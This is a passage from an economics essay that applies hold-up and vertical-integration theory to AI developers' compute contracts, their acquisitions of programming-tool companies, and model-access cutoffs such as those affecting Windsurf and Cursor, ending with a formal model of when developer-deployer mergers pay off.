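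Microsoft also stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as what Microsoft received for ending the exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same 20 per cent share of its revenue until 2030. These payments are now capped, but they are more certain because OpenAI can no longer end them by achieving AGI.

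Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds. By amending the agreement, Microsoft was to some extent permitting a change already under way.

This history meets most of the conditions of hold-up theory. Both companies made specific investments, the contract dealt badly with some important events, and the companies reopened it as circumstances changed. They publicly set out its terms four times between January 2025 and April 2026, which fits Williamson's emphasis on haggling.

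The theory explains the outcome less well. As the sums grew, the two companies loosened their ties instead of merging, and OpenAI won more freedom as it found other cloud providers. The public statements also give only the agreed terms and don't show that either company threatened to withhold anything, so honest bargaining over events that neither had foreseen would explain those terms equally well.

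### Anthropic's commitments

Other AI developers have combined investment with cloud contracts in a similar way. A staff report by the American competition regulator, the FTC (2025), covers such partnerships with the largest cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has taken money from all three and has since published many of its terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, and in its November amendments.

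Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, according to Sean's reading of the first November amendment. It owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the original filing that Anthropic can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

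In return, Amazon has promised up to $15 billion of further financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. The arrangement resembles the equity stake in the data-centre example, except that here the supplier is investing in its customer.

Journalists and analysts have published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranging from $475 billion to about $900 billion. Anthropic left the total blank in its first filing, and the figures it did give overlap, so writers added up different figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, began with purchases from cloud companies. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, counted chip contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses the total Anthropic gave on 10 November.

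| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases of cloud computing, including those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of compute deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity in 2028–31 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The cloud purchases, plus deals to lease chips |
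| $800 billion | Downing | Contracts for TPUs and GPUs |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | All compute and infrastructure commitments in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November, which run to 2045 |

None of these totals is the amount that Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, made up of the first three companies' minimums and the full $120.5 billion of the SpaceX deal. Anthropic can end the SpaceX deal early, so "at least" is too strong. Forlini seems to be mistaken in dating the $417 billion to the end of 2025, since Global Data Center Hub gives only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases not yet begun for that date. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions, such as a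 supplier finding the money to build, or comes with a right to cancel.

Anthropic owns very little of what it is paying for. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The prospectus also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them, although Forlini characterises the plan as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres. Rent on the chips comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

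The filing names Fluidstack, a data-centre developer, as one of the partners. Anthropic says its first such site opened in 2026. It commits to buildings early and to chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Anthropic controls the sites through leases rather than ownership, which makes this quasi-integration.

The chips may belong to a company that exists only to own them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, one such company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Epoch AI describes the guarantee as conditional support in case Anthropic stops paying. The lenders therefore rely partly on Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, shares the risk that Anthropic, the only lessee, leaves.

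Anthropic's own customers have promised it much less. At the end of June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, compared with the $276.2 billion of minimum payments it now owes to three cloud companies. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to close the gap by offering lower prices to customers who sign for several years and agree to a minimum.

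A company that worried only about hold-up would be unlikely to choose this position, because it leaves Anthropic paying for idle capacity if demand falls. According to EconoTimes, chief executive Dario Amodei explained the choice by saying that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that it would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little. To limit the risk of ordering too much, it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible. Anthropic also has money in reserve from raising $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

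### Renting from SpaceX

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX looks at first like a counterexample to the theory. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. But either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion of payments was certain at any time.

By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Zinner reports that neither company can now cancel one of the agreements until January 2027, or the other until March 2027. After that, the 90-day notice period applies.

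The chips may explain why both sides accepted such terms. The capacity runs on Nvidia GPUs, which SpaceX could use for Grok or rent to another developer if Anthropic left. Anthropic can already run Claude on three other kinds of chip. If neither side's investment is very specific to this deal, neither has much need for the protection of a long contract.

But replacing a supplier takes Anthropic longer than 90 days. If it has to buy compute 12 to 18 months ahead, a supplier that withdrew on 90 days' notice could leave a gap of 9 to 15 months. At the contract price of $3.1 billion a month, the missing capacity would have cost $28 billion to $47 billion.

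That overstates the danger, because other capacity is due to arrive in 2027 and Anthropic could cut back on research, which Downing reports used most of its compute in the first half of 2026. But once the initial periods end, SpaceX could ask for a higher price and threaten to leave. The investment here is specific in time, and the short notice period makes hold-up easier.

SpaceX runs a similar risk. One customer provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. Which company has the stronger position depends on the market. While developers are short of compute, SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic could replace SpaceX. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could leave and SpaceX would have to find another use for a very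 large number of GPUs.

Anthropic appears to pay extra for this flexibility. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that purchase to the company's move from profit to loss. Anthropic does not name the supplier. It plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier it drops.

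The SpaceX deal therefore fits the theory fairly well, since a buyer who wants a general-purpose asset for a short time does not need to own it or sign a long contract. But the deal is only weak support, because a buyer desperate for capacity might have accepted the same clause for a highly specific asset.

### Chip design and second sources

Chip design is the part of their compute that Anthropic and OpenAI have come closest to owning. OpenAI has its inference chip, Jalapeño, and Anthropic has begun designing its own chip. A design that suits one company's models is a specific asset, and hold-up theory implies that the company should own it.

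OpenAI has nevertheless kept even this asset from becoming too specific. Microsoft's expected purchases of Jalapeño would make the chip worth producing even if OpenAI changed its plans. In their April amendment, Microsoft and OpenAI also listed work on "next-generation silicon" among their continuing projects, so OpenAI is not designing all its chips alone.

A company can also gain from its own chip without using it much. If OpenAI can run some of its models on Jalapeño, it can more credibly refuse a high price from Nvidia, just as the publisher in Klein and colleagues' example would have been safer with a second press. The same reasoning applies to buying from Nvidia's competitors. OpenAI will deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs under a partnership between the two companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised OpenAI. Anthropic has arranged two gigawatts of AMD's chips,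 and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to the news site Forkast.

These two developers have mostly relied on long contracts and second sources. They have protected themselves against hold-up in nearly every way economists describe, including minimum payments, guarantees, suppliers' investments and software that runs on several chips, but they have seldom bought the assets themselves. Hold-up seems to explain the details of their contracts better than it explains a move into ownership, much as it did for the coal industry.

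This evidence comes from companies that contract for compute, and it may not apply to Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, which own much of theirs. When a company owns its data centres, outsiders have no lease to read, so it is hard to know what threat, if any, the company was avoiding. Google and Amazon also use their data centres for search, shopping and other companies' software, so they would have reasons to own them even if no AI developer worried about suppliers.

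Long contracts protect a developer less well when its supplier is also a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute but also build competing AI products. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has done either.

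Still, a contract reserves only the capacity that both sides agreed to when they signed it. Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs in the past and customers want more than it can supply. When it needs more than it has reserved, it has to ask suppliers that compete with it, and they can keep the capacity for themselves.

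## Why do developers buy the makers of programming tools?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, but since December 2025 they have bought several companies that make programming tools. This looks odd under hold-up theory, because the owner of a data centre can refuse to renew a lease, whereas anyone can download most of these tools for free and legally copy them.

### What a coding agent needs

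A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, lets a model work on software by giving commands to a computer. The model reads the output of each command and decides what to do next. To add a feature to a website, it might read some files, install a package of code that somebody else wrote, edit a few files, run the program and fix any errors it reports. It then saves the new version in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code.

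Each of these jobs may need a different tool, and the agent may repeat them hundreds of times. If it runs a project's tests 200 times during a task, a test runner that takes five seconds longer adds almost 17 minutes. Changes to a tool can also cause problems for the agent. A model that learned a command from older code may keep using it after the tool's developers have renamed it, and then has to work out why the command failed.

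### Four purchases

Anthropic said it was buying the company Bun to make Claude Code faster and more stable. Bun's software runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites, and also installs packages and runs tests. Claude Code is distributed as a Bun program, and Bun wrote when it announced the sale in December 2025 that "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks". By then, six months after Claude Code's public release, its annual revenue was running at $1 billion. The two teams had already worked together for months, and Anthropic credited that work with Claude Code's new installer.

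Astral makes tools for Python, another widely used programming language. Its uv installs packages and manages the environment a program runs in, Ruff finds common mistakes and tidies the code, and ty checks that a program doesn't, for example, treat text as a number. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Astral, because it wanted Codex to run tools, check results and maintain software as well as write it. It pointed to the millions of Python programmers who use the tools but didn't mention any use of them inside Codex.

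In June OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, whose cloud environments let an agent keep working after its user closes the laptop. Ona's agents run inside the customer's own cloud, where the customer controls what the agents can access. OpenAI said that Codex's most valuable work now took hours or days, and that large organisations wanted this kind of control. The two companies shared customers, but OpenAI did not mention itself using Ona's technology.

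Pierre Computer Company makes Trees, which displays a project's files, and Diffs, which shows what has changed in them. Both were already part of OpenAI's Codex app when OpenAI announced in November that it was buying Pierre. Pierre also runs Code Storage, a paid service that keeps code on its servers. OpenAI had recently built a system called Pando to speed up Git for its engineers and their agents, and it thought the systems around Git had to change as more work happened in parallel. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that some observers saw the deal as a challenge to Microsoft's GitHub.

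Hold-up can explain a purchase only if the buyer already depended on the seller. Anthropic clearly depended on Bun, and OpenAI depended on Pierre for a smaller part of Codex. OpenAI seems to have bought Astral and Ona for abilities it wanted Codex to have.

### Open-source licences as protection

Bun has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Astral's tools also have permissive licences. If Bun's owner had changed the licence and demanded money from Anthropic, Anthropic could have forked Bun, meaning developed its own version from the last free one, because the new licence would have applied only to later versions.

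The licence therefore limits what a seller can charge to roughly the cost of a fork. If Anthropic had needed five engineers at $400,000 a year each to maintain its own copy of Bun, it would not have had to pay the owner more than about $2 million a year, or 0.2% of what Claude Code was earning. It is as if the publisher in Klein and colleagues' printing example already owned the plans for the press and had the right to build another.

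Bun has itself used this protection against a supplier. Its engineers originally wrote it in Zig, an open-source programming language, and kept their own fork of Zig. Willison (2026) reports that they made the fork compile Bun four times faster but had no plans to contribute the change to Zig, because Zig refuses contributions written by AI. A Zig developer gave other reasons for not wanting the change. In May 2026 Bun switched from Zig to another language, Rust.

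Another risk of relying on a free tool is that its makers may run out of money or lose interest. Bun had raised $26 million and had no revenue. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, thought that Anthropic had mainly wanted to make sure somebody kept maintaining a tool it couldn't do without. That seems a more plausible motive than hold-up, although Bun had enough money for more than four years. Anthropic could also have paid for maintenance under a contract, much as Joskow's utilities bought coal. For several months before the sale, Bun's team had been giving priority to problems reported by the Claude Code team.

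Anthropic may also have worried about who else would buy Bun. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, discussed the company's future with many of Anthropic's competitors before choosing Anthropic.

### What a licence doesn't cover

Copying a tool's code is easy, but anyone who copies it doesn't get the people who understand it. They have to find maintainers, fix security flaws and persuade other users to switch, or else pay for all the upkeep themselves. This is an example of what Williamson calls human specificity, as is the Hungarian lamp-bulb machine.

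Programmers disagree about how serious the problem is for uv, which people downloaded more than 126 million times in the month before the Astral deal. Armin Ronacher, who created Rye, a tool that Astral took over and merged into uv, wrote in 2024 that uv was "very forkable and maintainable". On the day of the announcement, Douglas Creager of Astral said that nobody could guarantee how the company's motives might change, but that the licences made the worst case "fork and move on". Willison, who quotes both of them, trusted the Astral team but thought that only a real dispute would show how credible a fork was. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on a Python discussion forum, programmers compared uv with alternatives, and one planned to add a missing feature to Hatch, a competing tool.

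AI may be making forks cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes replacing 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, mostly by supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. A company that could rewrite Bun this way could presumably maintain a fork of it too.

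But Sumner had created Bun and was using a model Anthropic had not yet released. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an extremely thorough set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. A competitor could copy Bun's tests along with its code, but it would have to find its own expert.

Buying the company doesn't fully solve this problem for the buyer either. The power over employees that Hart and Moore described is weak here, because Bun's engineers could resign and keep developing a copy of its code. Anthropic has to retain them with good pay and interesting work.

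The buyer gets the right to decide what goes into the official version, which is a residual control right in Grossman and Hart's sense. Users of a free tool have no contract that settles which bugs its makers fix first or which features they add. Most users will accept the owner's choices because forking the tool is so much trouble, so the owner can change it a great deal before many of them leave.

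Hosted services give their customers even less protection. An open-source licence covers code, but not a running server or the data stored on it, so customers of Code Storage depend on Pierre in a way that users of Trees and Diffs do not. Astral also had a paid service, a private package registry called pyx, and Willison noticed that neither company mentioned it when they announced the sale.

### What happened after the sales

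The buyers promised to keep the open-source tools open, and so far they seem to have done so. Bun's makers said they would keep its MIT licence, continue developing it in public and still aim to replace Node.js, the most common way to run JavaScript on servers. In the summer of 2026 they released version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, with more than 2,900 fixes, and called it their biggest step in years towards compatibility with Node.js. Most of that work helps people who have never used Claude Code. Monthly downloads grew from about 7 million before the sale to more than 22 million by July, and Willison mentions no change of licence in his posts on Bun up to late August.

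Anthropic's own product did come first in one respect. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, while everyone else had to use a preview or wait more than a month longer for the stable release. This may have been as much a burden as an advantage, because Claude Code's users were testing the new version for everyone else. Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

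The evidence on Astral is thinner. Its founder promised to keep "building in the open", according to Astral, and OpenAI wrote that it "plans to support" the tools. Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) came out publicly on 28 July, four months after the sale was announced, with changes to uv's correctness, safety and compatibility with standards. We can't tell from one release whether Astral's priorities have moved towards Codex.

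Hosted products have fared much worse. Anthropic bought Stainless in May 2026. Stainless's software generated software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that programmers use to access a company's API, and it had produced every official SDK for Claude. OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare had used it too, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google*. In *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, the founder, Rattray (2026), announced that the service was closed to new customers from that day and that the company would wind down all its hosted products. Customers may keep and change the SDKs they already have, but they need another way to update them.

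OpenAI had done much the same with Neptune, which makes software for tracking how a model changes during training. OpenAI (2025) said the purchase would strengthen its research tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used Neptune's software for more than a year and planned to keep using it while winding down access for others. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* gives the service's closing date as 6 March 2026, after which customers could no longer log in or export their data.

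| Product | Buyer | How customers get it | After the sale or announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | Open-source download | Public releases continue |
| uv | OpenAI | Open-source download | Public releases continue |
| Trees and Diffs | OpenAI | Open-source download | OpenAI promises to keep them open |
| Code Storage | OpenAI | Hosted service | Customers can stay for now, and features will move into Codex |
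| Ona | OpenAI | Commercial service in the customer's cloud | Ona promises to keep its commitments until the sale closes |
| Stainless | Anthropic | Hosted service | Closed to new customers at once and winding down |
| Neptune | OpenAI | Hosted service | Shut down |

Whether competitors can keep using an acquired tool seems to depend more on its licence than on its buyer. Anthropic kept Bun open and closed Stainless, and a company can gain little by withdrawing software that the licence lets its competitors copy. Code Storage will be a useful test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reports that customers can continue to use it after the sale while OpenAI brings its features into Codex, but does not specify how long the separate service will last. One customer, Lovable, makes an AI tool for building applications, so it competes to some extent with Codex.

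### Engineers, joint design and rivals' tools

Hiring may explain these deals better than hold-up does. A developer that buys a company gets, all at once, a group of engineers who already work well together. The Astral and Ona teams were both to join the Codex team. Part of Codex is a Rust program, and Willison thought that one of Astral's Rust engineers might alone be worth the price. Willison also warned, from experience, that a company may buy a team and its product and later keep only the team. That is roughly what happened to Stainless. OpenAI made other purchases in the same few months, including the testing firm Promptfoo, which suggests that it was assembling a larger group of engineers and products.

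Techzine's *As Anthropic claims the enterprise, OpenAI fights back with Ona deal* reports that Anthropic dominated long-running agent work in large companies, and that OpenAI bought Ona's people and technology to catch up quickly. Building the same technology would have taken OpenAI time, and Ona already had the trust of cautious customers. Ona said these included the oldest bank in the United States, and that weekly use of its agents had grown thirteenfold since the start of the year.

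Joint design is a weaker explanation than the announcements make it seem. Anthropic and Bun built Claude Code's installer together while they were still separate companies. Willison doubted that building Ruff and ty into Codex would achieve much more than telling the agent when to run them. Ownership probably helped with Bun's Rust rewrite, since few outside companies could have used an unreleased model so heavily, but that benefited Bun and was only indirectly a reason for Anthropic to buy it.

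The most worrying possibility is that a developer wants influence over tools its rivals also need. When Anthropic bought Bun, the competing agents OpenCode and FactoryAI were built on it. Willison worried that OpenAI might use uv as leverage against Anthropic. An owner could use a tool this way without changing its licence, by fixing its own agent's problems first or designing new features around that agent. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary product decisions.

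Nobody has shown that either company has done so. OpenCode still ran on Bun in July 2026, and each company has a reason for restraint. Codex users may well use Bun, and Claude Code users may well use uv, so if either company favoured its own agent too openly, the other could respond in kind or pay for a fork. Smaller makers of coding agents have no popular tool to retaliate with and little money to maintain a fork.

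## Why do developers move into applications and distribution?

A developer that rents a data centre risks hold-up by the data centre's owner. When it sells access to its model, it becomes the supplier, and the application maker bears that risk because its investment is specific to the model. The application maker can't copy Claude or GPT if the owner turns hostile, as it could copy Bun, because those models run only on servers that their developers control or license.

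The maker of a coding assistant writes instructions to suit one model, tests for the mistakes that model tends to make, and studies which of its suggestions programmers accept. Much of this work is worth less with another model. The model's supplier can raise its price, stop selling access, or release a competing application, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

### Windsurf

Windsurf was a coding tool that offered models from several developers. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic told the company it was cutting off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought from it directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It could get some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough, so it removed the models for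 free users unless they supplied their own key, which bills usage to their Anthropic account. It also offered a 25% discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported acquisition was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, adding that Anthropic was also short of compute. Techzine (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still an independent company.

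OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's team, and the company was bought by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin (Asplund, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*). By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a Claude model again, this time Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's first explanation better than the second, although Anthropic may have found more capacity in those six weeks.

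Windsurf was vulnerable because it could not replace its supplier quickly, the reason hold-up theory gives. It also had no contract guaranteeing supply for more than a few days, or at least mentioned none. Anthropic's action wasn't a hold-up in the strict sense, because it turned down a customer who wanted to pay and didn't ask for better terms. Other application makers could conclude that a report that they were being sold to one developer might lead another to cut off their access to its models.

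### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor faced the same problem on a larger scale. It too began by passing programmers' requests to other companies' models, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million by the end of 2024, up from $1 million about a year earlier. In February 2025 Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, launched Claude Code. Asplund estimates that by late 2025 Claude Code was earning more than Cursor.

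Asplund also puts Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20 per cent, meaning it spent roughly $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid. Much of that spending presumably went to model developers. Anthropic pays only the running costs when it uses Claude in its own product, so it could charge programmers less than Cursor and still make money.

Cursor responded by training its own models, called Composer, the first of which came out in late 2025. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and Composer 2 added further training on text and code. Programmers now use Composer 2.5, which was adapted from Kimi K2.5, for routine work, according to TechTalks. But Cursor said in April 2026 that it had been "bottlenecked" by a shortage of compute for training.

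SpaceX had compute to spare but a weak position in coding when it made a deal with Cursor. Cursor would train models on SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, and SpaceX would either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. The $10 billion consisted of a $1.5 billion break-up fee in cash and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee", according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, Franco Granda, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, called the deal an admission that xAI was behind (Granda, 2026).

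These terms protected Cursor from hold-up. Training together would tie Cursor's models to SpaceX's machines, and SpaceX could then have offered a lower price for the company. Fixing the price first prevented that, and the $10 billion fee would compensate Cursor if SpaceX walked away. The fee also made a purchase more likely, because buying Cursor cost SpaceX only about $50 billion more than walking away. That was roughly the valuation at which Cursor had reportedly been trying to raise money, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026).

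SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor on 16 June, two trading days after its shares began trading on Nasdaq, and paid in shares, according to *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. SpaceX's market value had doubled since April, so the $60 billion price came to about 2 per cent of the company instead of 5 per cent. That gave SpaceX a good reason to use its fixed-price option, whatever it thought of vertical integration. IDC estimates Cursor's annualised revenue at about $2.6 billion and Asplund at $4 billion, so SpaceX paid roughly 15 to 23 times revenue.

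SpaceX wanted data as well as customers from its purchase of Cursor. It said in its share prospectus that Cursor's records of programmers' requests and design decisions could help improve models such as Grok, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. When the sale closed on 14 August, Cursor said it would gain "the compute to build stronger models that are also more economical to run".

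SpaceX and Cursor combined compute, model and application before SpaceX owned Cursor. In July they jointly introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding and office work, as Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. A contract was therefore enough for the joint training, much as it had been for Anthropic and Bun. But they may have worked together so closely only because they expected to merge. A contract would also have had to specify who could use Cursor's data, for what, and for how long, while ownership settles those questions in SpaceX's favour.

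### What Cursor lost by joining SpaceX

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

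Cursor had 11 weeks to prepare, whereas Windsurf had less than one week. Cursor also depended less on the supplier it was losing. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, but IDC (2026) noted that this would not have matched the way Cursor selects models and handles billing. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic as a result.

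Anthropic had as much reason as OpenAI to stop selling to Cursor, which competes directly with Claude Code. But Anthropic rents a great deal of compute from SpaceX, and each company could now hurt the other by withdrawing. That may be one reason Anthropic has not followed OpenAI's example.

OpenAI did not carry out its threat. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output.

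IDC had read the cut-off as a sign that OpenAI would give up revenue to control how programmers reach its best models. The December agreement makes that explanation less convincing, because better protection against distillation would not have changed OpenAI's mind if it had mainly wanted to push programmers towards Codex. The agreement fits OpenAI's own explanation better, although the threat may also have helped OpenAI get better terms. If so, this was an ordinary case of hold-up, in which the change-of-ownership clause gave OpenAI bargaining power.

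The cases of Cursor and Windsurf suggest that an application can lose access to other developers' models when one developer buys it. An independent coding tool can buy models from every developer because it poses little threat to any of them. Once one developer owns it, the others have to consider whether selling to it helps a competitor. The application may therefore be worth less after the acquisition, unless the buyer's own models are good enough to replace any it loses.

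### A model of when integration helps

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; last revised November 2026) sets out this trade-off in a mathematical model with three companies: an established developer, a "deployer" that turns the developer's AI model into an application, and a rival developer that arrives later.

In the first period, the developer sets a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η₁. Openness covers everything that makes an AI model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable parameters. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the AI model. In the economic model, effort, quality and use are the same number, so a better application gets proportionally more use. The effort costs the deployer c × Q₁² / (1 + η₁), where c is a constant, so more openness makes adaptation cheaper.

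In the second and last period, the rival offers an equally capable model, and the deployer chooses between the two developers, which both charge the low fee and are fully open. If the deployer stays with the first, what it learned in the first period lowers its costs by a factor of 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of model-specific learning. If it switches, it loses that benefit, but whatever the first developer made public helps it adapt the rival's model, which lowers its costs by a factor of 1 + η₁ instead. Since everything else is equal, the deployer stays only if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁.

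Openness thus brings the developer more business now and makes its customer easier to lose later. Xu and colleagues find that it has three sensible strategies:

| Strategy | When it pays | First-period fee | Openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak learning | High | Full | Deployer switches to the rival |
| Defend | Moderate learning | High | Restricted | Deployer stays |
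| Dominate | Strong learning | Low | Partial, but more than under Defend | Deployer stays |

If the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears, so the deployer keeps all the revenue from each unit of use and puts more effort into adaptation. In the main version of the model, the merged company also has to use its own AI model in both periods, so it can never switch to the rival's.

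Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each unit of use brings in 5, the fee is either 2.50 or 0.50, openness ranges from 0 to 1.5, and c is 1. The deployer's best effort in the first period is then (1 + η₁) × (5 − fee) / 2.

If learning is weak, say k = 0.10, the developer harvests. The deployer's first-period effort is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2, or about 3.1. Its learning is worth only 0.3, below the openness of 1.5, so it switches to the rival's model, and its second-period effort rises to 14.1. After a merger, first-period effort doubles to about 6.3 because there is no fee, but second-period effort is only 10.2 because the merged company has given up the rival's model, which would have been easier to adapt.

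If learning is strong, say k = 0.25, the developer charges the low fee and keeps the deployer as a customer. The deployer's effort is 5.1 at first and 12.9 later, and a merger raises these figures to 6.3 and 16.0. The merged company loses nothing by giving up the rival's model because it would not have used it.

With these numbers, the formulas give the following totals. Joint profit is the developer's and deployer's combined profit, and welfare is joint profit plus the rival's profit and the benefit to users.

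| Strength of learning (k) | Joint profit, separate | Joint profit, merged | Welfare, separate | Welfare, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 154.2 | 112.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 154.2 | 138.7 |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 145.4 | 203.4 |

In the middle row, the two companies gain 2.5 by merging, while users and the rival lose much more. In this example, a merger is profitable when k is above about 0.12 but raises welfare only when k is above about 0.18. So two companies' decision to merge doesn't show that anyone else is better off.

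The Windsurf and Cursor cases give only hints about how strong model-specific learning is in coding tools. Cursor's users could switch between several developers' models inside one product, and Windsurf recommended Gemini within days of losing Claude. That suggests that much of the experience a coding tool company gains with one model carries over to others. In an extension of the theoretical model, such transferable experience makes it harder for a developer to keep its deployer. Xu and colleagues propose measuring the effect by giving application teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much it costs them to adapt that model and a competing one to new tasks.

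In the main version of the economic model, the merged company uses only its own AI model. SpaceX has not done this either, since Grok Build still offers OpenAI's models. Another extension lets the merged company use the rival's AI model for part of its work. Users are then better off, although welfare can fall again if learning becomes strong enough that the company chooses to stop using the rival's model. The economic model leaves out Cursor's actual problem, which was that its outside supplier threatened to leave.

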